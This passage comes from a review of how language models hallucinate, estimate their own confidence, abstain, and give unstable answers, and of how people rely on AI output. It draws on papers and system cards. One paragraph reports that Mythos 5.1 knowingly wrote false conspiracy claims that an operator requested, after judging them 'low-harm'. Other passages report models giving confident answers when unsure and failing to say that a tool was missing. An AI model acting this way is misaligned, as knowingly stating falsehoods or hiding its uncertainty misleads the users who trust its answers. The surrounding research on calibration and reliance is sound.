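where *N* is the number of training statements and *s* is the share that appear once. With *s* at 20% and 100 million statements, the minimum is about 18%, less δ. With one million statements it is only about 8%, so the rule of thumb that the error rate is at least *s* needs a very large collection.

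The formula uses facts that appear once in the training data to estimate how many others don't appear at all. It doesn't imply that models get the once-mentioned facts wrong. A model may well learn a birthday from a single obituary, and the strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in the test.

The result also doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as an imitation of human text, so δ would be large and the formula would allow an error rate of zero. Post-training can move a model in that direction, and it does change calibration. GPT-4, released in 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

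### Why grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under that rule, even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might rank "I don't know" below a passable answer containing false claims.

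They propose that tests state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper misprints it as 2.) At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline.

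| Chance of being right | Usual grading | With 3 points off for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Declines to answer | 0 | 0 |

Several school exams have used penalties like this, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want them in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate test for hallucinations has little influence if every other test rewards guessing. When a test states its confidence target, the best strategy is to answer only when confidence exceeds that target, whatever it is. Testers can then vary the target and check whether the model's behavior changes accordingly.

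The argument about grading is plausible, but it rests on incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both rules to measure the penalty's effect. The scheme also depends on the model estimating its chances realistically. If a model estimates an 80% chance of being right when the true chance is 60%, answering has an estimated gain of 0.2 points but an actual average loss of 0.6.

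### How often models decline to answer

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post that accompanied the paper, compares two small OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The comparison shows how much the choice of grading method matters. The last two columns below are calculated from the post's figures.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right when it answered | Average score with 3 points off |
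|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% | −0.56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% | −2.01 |

The older o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy than the newer model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model is clearly better at declining to answer. But when it did answer, it was wrong more often than right, and under the stricter rule it would have scored higher by declining every question.

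Reasoning may help a model recognize when to decline. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoning models from 2024, left questions unanswered more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, almost never declined.

Developers publish results like these in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, includes results on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of questions on 41 topics that the model must answer without searching. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. It declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The two increases must have been about the same size, because the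 net score barely moved.

Users need a model's rates of wrong answers and abstentions separately, because very different models can have the same net score. A score of 0.57 could come from a model that answers 57% of questions correctly and declines the rest, or from one that answers everything, with 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, the first model would still score 0.57, but the second would score only 0.14. Subtracting one point makes guessing worthwhile whenever a model is more than 50% sure, which may suit a trivia game but not a question about drug doses.

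*Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that this earlier Anthropic model ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and first on the overall index. But it ranked 15th on a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it doesn't have the right one. For example, suppose one model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 15 of the other 20, while another knows 40 and guesses wrongly on 20 of the other 60. The first makes fewer errors in total, but it guesses wrongly on 75% of the questions it can't answer, compared with 33% for the second, so its users get less warning when it doesn't know.

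In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a similar fault, with "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. False answers do not always come from a lack of knowledge. When a service operator's instructions called for a conspiracy theory, such as that the moon landing was faked, Mythos 5.1 sometimes noted in its reasoning that the claim was false, judged it "low-harm" and wrote it anyway.

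OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. Astra could make fewer errors because it has more knowledge or because it declines to answer more often, and the error rate alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

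Another OpenAI test comes closer to measuring whether a model reports what it lacks. It used tasks that would normally require a web search but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention in its final message that the tool was unavailable. A missing tool is easier to report than a missing fact, though, because the model receives a clear sign that the tool isn't there.

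### Signs of familiarity inside a model

To decline at the right moments, a model needs an internal signal that distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found such a signal for names in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google that newer models have since surpassed. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler components, each of which tends to be active for one kind of input. Some components became active when the model processed the name of a film, city, song or athlete it could recall facts about, and others when it processed an unfamiliar name.

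The researchers then changed these components to test whether they affected the answers. Strengthening the component for unfamiliar names made the model decline to answer questions about well-known athletes, and strengthening the one for familiar names made it invent facts about people who did not exist. The researchers had found these components in the base model, but the same ones controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training taught the model to use a sign of familiarity it already had.

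*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. A group of components that favored declining to answer was active by default for any question, and components that respond to familiar names switched it off. The name Michael Jordan switched the group off, so the model answered that he plays basketball. The model declined to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented name, because the group stayed active. When the researchers artificially switched the group off, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

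The same mechanism can misfire without any tampering. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. According to the researchers, his name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, although the model could not recall an actual paper, and it then produced a plausible title.

A model can recognize a name without knowing the fact a user asks about, and users should expect errors when this happens. It may decline to answer about a person whose name it doesn't recognize, but invent the birthday, thesis title or salary of someone moderately famous. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

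This is fairly strong evidence that such components exist and affect answers, because changing them changed what the models did. It is weaker evidence about hallucination in general, because both studies used small models and mostly simple questions about named people or things. Anthropic's researchers also report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An internal sign may also exist without being visible to users.

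### Can models predict their own success?

Users can ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task. This is most useful before a long task, when a realistic forecast could save hours. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested such forecasts on programming tasks, where automatic tests show whether the code works.

In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The instructions warned that a failure after a confident prediction would have serious consequences. The researchers turned off written reasoning so that reasoning models could not solve a task before predicting whether they would succeed.

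Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most still ranked the tasks better than chance, tending to give higher estimates to those they went on to solve. So a model's "90%" was too high as a probability, but a task it rated at 90% was somewhat more likely to be solved than one it rated at 60%. More capable models did not generally make better estimates. Only the Claude family became less overconfident and better at ranking as capability rose, but most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

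The second experiment penalized mistakes. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for working code and charging $1 for code that failed. A model could decline any contract, and it learned the outcome of each one it accepted. The researchers ran 512 such sequences and chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

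GPT-4.1 (2025) hardly changed with experience, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) became more selective, accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models also earned much more by the end than at the start.

These models had learned mostly to be more cautious, and little about where their limits were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped accepting the tasks it had rated lowest all along, but it became no better at distinguishing the tasks it could solve from those it couldn't. The people in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game also became warier after a run of errors without learning which answers to doubt. Even on the ninth contract, every model's average forecast of success was above 50%, although it could solve only half of the tasks. Given these inflated estimates, the models accepted or declined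 tasks roughly as a careful bettor would.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 realistic software repairs, taking up to 70 actions on each and updating their forecast after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each problem. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on repairs that would succeed and more slowly on those that would fail. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, was the only one to become substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten configurations were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after the first action, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

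The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, and newer systems may forecast better. The tasks were all programming, and the experiments did not compare models with people. Barkan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cash and colleagues that did, using trivia and drawings. It found that models judged their own answers about as accurately as people or better, though people are not very good at this either.

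### What users hear in "I'm not sure"

Even if a model has a useful sign of doubt, it still has to convey that doubt to the user, and most chatbots do so in words rather than numbers. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested how such words affected 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Their accuracy seems to have improved because they relied less on the system's wrong answers, although some overreliance remained.

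An impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. The impersonal phrase may sound as if medicine has no settled answer, while the first-person one suggests that the system itself doesn't know. Because the researchers wrote the answers, the experiment tested how people react to doubt, but not whether a real model would express it when it should.

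By default, models seem to express too little of their uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence in each answer, calculated from the probabilities they gave to possible answers, with readers' estimates of the chance that the answer was right. The models included GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now obsolete. Readers who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated the answers' accuracy, and their estimates were worse than the models' internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate.

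The researchers then had the models adjust their wording to match their internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. So the models already had information about their own reliability that their usual answers left out, and they could convey it by changing only their wording.

That works only if the words match the numbers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (*Consistent but Miscalibrated*, 2026) tested how well nine models can put someone else's probabilities into words. They gave each model 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as the chance of a catastrophic flood next year. The model had to choose one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. Likelihood and certainty are easy to confuse. When the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified processed meat as a carcinogen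 in 2015, many people thought the classification described how much processed meat raises the risk of cancer, rather than whether it can cause cancer.

The researchers repeated every question ten times and varied the setting, from cancer to restaurant tips. Most models usually chose the same term when the question was the same, but the terms often did not follow the numbers. A model might call a higher risk "unlikely" and a lower one "likely". The score for this runs from 0 to 1, and it rewards putting the terms in the right order and using all seven. (Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call it calibration, but it does not measure how often a model is right.)

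| Model | Likelihood | Certainty of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |

The other models were smaller, and most did worse. GPT-5.4, a leading model of early 2026, was the exception on likelihood, where it gave the same term every time and its choices came close to the meanings experts assign to these words. But no model scored above 0.40 on certainty. They tended to choose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the data. Giving them the summary figures instead of a list of raw estimates did not help, so the difficulty was in choosing the words.

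The low scores for certainty probably make the models look worse than they are. In the simulated data, estimates of a risk typically varied by about 1 to 7 percentage points. Few people would call any of these ranges "completely uncertain", yet a model that never uses the term loses points. When the researchers measured certainty by how widely the estimates were spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

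If a developer already has a probability, ordinary software can put it into words without a language model. It can apply a published scale, such as the one climate scientists use, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and show the number beside the word. For most questions that people type into a chatbot, nobody has such a probability, so the model is still needed. One way to get a number is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often the answer changes.

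## How can unstable results be measured and shown?

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a user who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. Rewording the question can also change the answer, and so can switching to an equally accurate model from a different training run. Users can repeat or reword a question, but usually only the developer can compare models from different training runs.

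### Asking the same question again

A language model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may correctly answer "KRAS G12C" on one attempt and incorrectly answer "KRAS G12D" on the next. Counting such changes is difficult because software that compares text would treat "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how much the answers differ in meaning instead. Their method has four steps:

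1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Have a language model compare the answers, and group two answers together if each implies the other.
3. Work out what share of the ten answers falls into each group.
4. Compute the entropy of those shares, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is a group's share.

Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with five, three and two answers. The semantic entropy is

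−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, and 1.03 nats is about 1.49 bits. The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, if they all mean the same thing, to ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if they all mean different things. Entropy calculated from exact wordings instead of meanings would also be 2.30 nats for a model that phrased one answer in ten ways.

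This version needs only the answers, so anyone can use it with any chatbot. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave to its words, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two work about equally well.

They tested the method on six open models from 2023, all now obsolete, using five sets of questions. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong answer 79% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure was 69% for entropy based on wording and 70% for having the model judge whether its own answer was true.

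The grouping step can go wrong. When researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Whether such a difference should count depends on why the user is asking.

Longer texts are harder to compare, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. The researchers had a language model split each biography written by GPT-4 into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it took many extra calls to the model for a single page of text.

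### Answers that are wrong every time

A semantic entropy of 0 shows only that the model keeps giving the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't help when a model has learned a misconception from its training text and repeats it on every attempt.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, about a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain whose doctors were testing her for Lyme disease. They repeated the question with the possible answers in different orders. One version changed its answer with the order, while the other always chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. Repeating the question this way would warn a user about the first version but would make the second look reliable.

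Ganesh and colleagues also examined existing hallucination detectors and concluded that these mostly check whether an answer is consistent, rather than whether it is correct.

This limitation may matter more as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones, or more. Suppose a small model makes 30 errors on a test and a larger one makes 15, and 10 of each model's errors are consistent. Asking again could expose 20 of the small model's errors, or two thirds, but only 5 of the larger model's, or one third.

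A second model can help detect errors that a model makes consistently, because these errors often differ between models. *Too Consistent to Detect* describes a detector that also uses a second model's internal activity. The detector caught substantially more of these errors in three model families, but it would not help where both models learned the same misconception.

### Confidence in an answer and in the model's ability

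When a model gives different answers to the same question, its confidence can mean either the chance that one particular answer is right or how often the model gets such a question right. The first is useful to a user who already has an answer, and the second to a user deciding whether to ask the model at all. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the match between confidence and the correctness of one answer *response calibration*, and the match between confidence and the model's success rate on a question *capability calibration*.

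Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70 of 100 attempts. As a statement about its ability, 70% is exactly right. As a statement about one answer, it is always somewhat off, because each answer is either right or wrong, and the ideal confidence would be 100% for the right ones and 0% for the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues show that the two kinds of error differ by a fixed amount. For a question that the model gets right with probability *p*,

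(*s* − *p*)² = average of (*s* − *c*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

where *s* is the confidence and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, the left side is 0. The average on the right is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and *p*(1 − *p*) is also 0.21. Grading confidence against single answers therefore penalizes an accurate estimate of ability for randomness that the estimate correctly describes.

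Ability also differs from consistency. The version of Llama that always chose tetracycline was perfectly consistent on that question but had a success rate of zero.

Yang and colleagues measured success rates by having three small open models answer each question 100 times. They compared those rates with estimates made before the model answered. One estimate was the confidence the model stated when asked. Another came from a probe, a simple formula they trained to predict success from the model's internal activity. The table converts their scores into typical errors in percentage points, for an easier and a harder set of factual questions.

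| Model and questions | Random number | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, TriviaQA | 52 | 52 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 54 | 50 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b, TriviaQA | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Olmo-3-7B, SimpleQA | 56 | 52 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 56 | 68 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-20b, SimpleQA | 55 | 43 | 16 |

On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was a worse guide than a random number. The probes did much better, but SimpleQA is so hard for small models that a probe can score well by almost always predicting failure. On TriviaQA, even the probes were typically off by about a third of the scale.

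Developers can correct a model's stated confidence if they have similar questions with known answers. When Yang and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, the typical error in its stated confidence fell from 68 points to 16. The correction is based on the questions with known answers, so it may fail on topics they do not cover.

The success rate also predicts whether trying again is worthwhile. If a model gets a question right 30% of the time, the chance of at least one right answer in four attempts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Retrying is useful for code, which the user can run to test it, but much less useful for a historical date, because the user still has to work out which of the four answers is right.

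### Changing the words of the question

A model can give the same answer every time it sees one wording of a question, yet consistently give a different answer when the wording changes. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers asked language models to pick the most important genes from an experiment's results. Two similar instructions produced different lists from identical data, even where each instruction gave nearly the same list every time. The instructions differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been following them correctly. Still, a scientist who tried only one instruction would not have seen that the list depended on the phrasing.

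Average accuracy can hide changes in a model's individual answers. Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 mostly older models, including GPT-NeoX-20B, which got about 29% of the questions right on Med-HALT, a medical test, however they arranged the prompt. Yet its answers to 52% of the questions changed in at least one arrangement. That figure can rise but not fall as researchers try more arrangements, so it doesn't mean that a single rearrangement changes half the answers. The model was also probably guessing a lot, since it got only about 29% right.

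Some of the right answers were unstable too. On Med-HALT and another test, models scored 25% to 30%, but only 15% to 20% of their answers were both right and stable across prompts. Ganesh and colleagues argue that people should treat an unstable right answer as cautiously as an unstable wrong one, since a slightly different prompt would have produced a wrong answer.

Stronger models seem far steadier, at least on clear questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a test on 1,037 questions from the US law-school admission test. The researchers gave the models either no special instructions, an instruction to act as an expert, or a fixed format to follow. The leading models scored 97% to 99% in every case, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did slightly worse on logical reasoning with the fixed format.

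High accuracy also limits how many individual answers can change. If a model gives two different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. Two prompts that each score 97% can therefore produce different answers on at most 6% of the questions. At 29% accuracy, every answer could change, because the model can switch from one wrong answer to another.

The law-school result probably understates the problem for ordinary use. The researchers changed the instructions around the questions, but the questions themselves were professionally written and had a single right answer. Users often leave out details or ask ambiguous questions. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, concludes that later models still react to wording, though in different ways. They no longer depend on carefully chosen examples in the prompt, but phrasing, the requested format, the order of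 a conversation and the available tools can change what they do.

Web search can add instability. Ganesh and colleagues found that giving models retrieved documents reduced errors overall but also made some answers depend on the prompt in a new way, because different wordings retrieved different documents.

The worst wordings are hard to predict, so nobody can give users a reliable list of phrases to avoid. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarizes a study by Cao and colleagues in which even strong open models did much worse on the least favorable of several equivalent prompts. Users can check for this instability by asking an important question in two or three ways.

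### Equally accurate models that disagree

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures of how far results depend on the choice between equally accurate models, such as the two versions of the bird program. Both compare the model that the developers intend to use with every other model whose accuracy is the same or only slightly lower. Ambiguity is the share of people whose result would change under at least one of those alternatives. Discrepancy is the largest share whose results would change if the developers switched to a single alternative.

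The paper illustrates this with 100 cases and four simple models. In terms of loans, suppose the cases are four groups of 25 applicants.

| Group | Would repay | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| 2 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 3 | Yes | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 4 | No | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

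Each model is wrong about one group, so all four are 75% accurate. If the bank uses model A, switching to any other model would change the results of 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. But every group would get a different result from at least one of the other models, so the ambiguity is 100%.

Models A, C and D would approve a loan for an applicant in group 3, but model B would refuse it. If the bank happened to choose B, it would turn down someone who would have repaid, and it could not defend choosing B as more accurate. An explanation of the refusal might correctly describe how B reached it without mentioning that three equally good models would have approved the loan.

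Marx and colleagues applied their measures to eight sets of US criminal-justice records. One came from the news organization ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The researchers trained their own simple models on the ProPublica records to predict rearrest. When they allowed alternative models with an error rate up to one percentage point higher, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%.

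Unstable predictions can also affect some groups more than others. In a related set of records on violent crime, the prediction depended on the choice of model for 72.9% of African Americans, compared with 37.2% of white people.

The ambiguity figure is a worst case because, for each person, the researchers searched for the most accurate model that would change that person's prediction. One such model had the same error rate as the original and changed hardly anyone else's prediction. Developers would be unlikely to end up with such a model by accident. When the researchers trained 1,100 models conventionally, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. These lower figures are closer to what ordinary retraining would change, but the higher ones show how many people would get a different prediction from some nearly equally accurate model.

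Here too, models can agree and be wrong. In the rearrest records, the original model was wrong about 32.7% of people, and the alternative that differed from it most was wrong about 33.6%. The two disagreed about 16.8% of people, which implies that they made the same mistake about nearly 25%. So when they agreed, they were wrong roughly 30% of the time.

As with reworded questions, higher accuracy leaves less room for disagreement. Two models that are wrong 2% and 3% of the time can disagree about at most 5% of people, but two models that predict rearrest, and are each wrong about a third of the time, could disagree about up to two-thirds.

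Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy as routinely as test errors. They suggest that an organization could give the favorable result to people on whom the models conflict, or not use a model at all. In the loan example, the first option would mean approving all 100 applicants, including the 50 who would not repay. The organization could also have the system abstain when the models conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which extends the two measures to risk scores, points out that the abstention rate would then equal the ambiguity. For the rearrest predictions, people would have to decide 44% of cases without the model.

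Language models also vary between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained models that differed only in their random starting points. Late in training, the predictions of larger models grew more alike again, but those of smaller models did not. Predictions converged less reliably for rare words than for common ones, which is consistent with treating disagreement between models as a sign of limited training data.

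### What people do when answers conflict

A system can show users that its results are unstable by giving them more than one answer. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 252 people and a single question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages that the researchers had generated with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and edited. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others argued for Germany. Participants then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's ability.

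When the passages agreed, nearly everyone who had started with a different answer adopted the AI's. When one of three passages disagreed with the other two, fewer people went along with the majority. The table combines the paper's counts.

| Passages | Gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | Gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agreed | 18 of 19 (95%) | 36 of 38 (95%) |
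| Three, with one disagreeing | 11 of 16 (69%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |

Showing disagreement seems to have reduced overreliance by 26 percentage points, although with so few people this could be chance. It also reduced acceptance of right answers by 24 points. People became more skeptical of the AI without getting better at telling when it was wrong.

How useful disagreement is as a warning depends on how often it appears with right and wrong answers. Suppose a system shows three passages for each of 1,000 questions, and each passage has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right on about 896 questions, and one passage will disagree on 384 of those. The majority will be wrong on about 104, with a disagreement on 96. Nearly every wrong majority will come with a warning, but four out of five warnings will appear when the majority is right. If the system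 tends to repeat the same error across passages, more of its wrong answers will come with no warning.

Participants also rated the AI's ability slightly lower when its passages conflicted. Their average comprehension scores were about the same whether or not the passages agreed. Lee and colleagues report that inconsistency improved comprehension, but the benefit appears only after a statistical adjustment for other differences, such as how many passages were correct, and it was clear with two passages but not with three. Some participants said the differences had made them stop and think.

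Many people who read three passages accepted the majority answer, and the extra reading may have led some to skim. The researchers recommend showing two answers when a system is less than about 90% accurate and one when it is more accurate. That threshold comes from simulations based on a single question, so it is at best a rough guide. Some participants also thought that conflicting passages meant the AI had looked up wrong information or become confused by what it read, when it actually generates text partly at random. Seeing the disagreement alerted them to a possible problem with the answer, but they still misunderstood how the system works.

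Contradictions within one answer can be a warning too. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults each answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answers came from GPT-4o and the search engine Perplexity in 2024, and the researchers made half of them wrong. Some of the answers included an explanation, some included links to sources, and some had both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

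| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only an answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding only sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points without lowering it for right ones.

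Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who clicked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Careful people may click more, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which users can't always count on.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

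It is hard to tell how much of this difference came from noticing the contradiction. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so they were comparing different questions, some of which may have been easier. In all three cases the explanation also contained the facts needed to work out the right answer. An explanation that contradicted itself about a side issue would help readers much less.

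Kim and colleagues could not measure how much contradictions reduce trust in right answers, because none of their explanations for right answers contained one. They suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. Before anyone relies on that, an experiment would need to test it on right answers with a faulty detail in the explanation, since highlighting the fault could lead people to reject the answers.

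A system can also deliberately give explanations both for and against a claim. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 80 people who checked factual claims. People relied too much on a language model when its explanation was wrong. Explanations for and against the claim reduced this overreliance, but people who read them did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine. In the same experiments, reading the model's ordinary explanations was faster than searching and about as accurate overall, but searching gave better protection against a convincing mistake.

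## How are a system's failure patterns found and put into words?

Users want to know which kinds of question call for caution. A developer who has tested a system on thousands of cases has the evidence in a long list of right and wrong answers. Nobody can memorize such a list, so the developer has to reduce it to a few failure patterns that people can remember and recognize in new cases.

Domino, a program from 2022, finds a model's failure patterns by grouping its errors by similarity, and then describes each group. It doesn't account for the model's users, who may already distrust the model on those cases or may do even worse on their own.

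### How IntegrAI finds and describes a region

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, take the users into account with an algorithm called IntegrAI. Their main example is a program that looks for traffic lights in blurred pictures taken from cars. IntegrAI has six steps:

1. It starts with a record of each picture's right answer, the program's answer, the answer a person gave alone, and whether a person working with the program relied on it.
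2. It gives each picture a position in space, using a model called CLIP that places pictures close to the text that would describe them. The program's output becomes part of the position.
3. It searches for a region where one rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most mistakes compared with what people do now.
4. It adds that region to its list and searches again, counting only the mistakes that the existing rules would leave.
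5. It gives a language model such as GPT-3.5 captions of 15 pictures from inside the region and 5 from outside, and asks what sets the region apart.
6. It finds the picture outside the region that fits the description best and the one inside that fits it worst, and asks for a better description. It can repeat this step several times.

The gain from teaching users about a region depends heavily on what they already do there. Suppose a region contains 100 pictures, and the program is right on 50 of them while people alone are right on 80. If people rely on the program for 60 pictures, whether or not it is right, they make 30 mistakes on those and 8 on the other 40. Ignoring the program would cut the total from 38 mistakes to 20, a gain of 18. If people already ignored the program there, the gain would be zero, so IntegrAI would leave the region out.

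One region contained pictures of highways at night with no cars. The language model first described it as "the highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather". It missed the lack of cars because captions mention the cars in a picture but not their absence. IntegrAI then found a counterexample, a picture of a city street at night with many cars, which was outside the region but too close to this description. After two rounds of such counterexamples, the description specified "a clear and uncongested highway during the night".

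Examples from outside the region also keep descriptions from becoming too general. The language model described pictures that contained an apple as "fruit" when it was given only those pictures, but as "apple" when it was also given pictures without apples.

Mozannar and colleagues calculated how many mistakes people would make if they exactly followed the rules for ten regions. For traffic lights, the error rate was 17.8% with IntegrAI's regions and 18.9% with Domino's. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, it was 45.3% with IntegrAI's and 48.1% with Domino's, but a standard clustering method did as well as IntegrAI. On two other datasets, IntegrAI and Domino were nearly equal.

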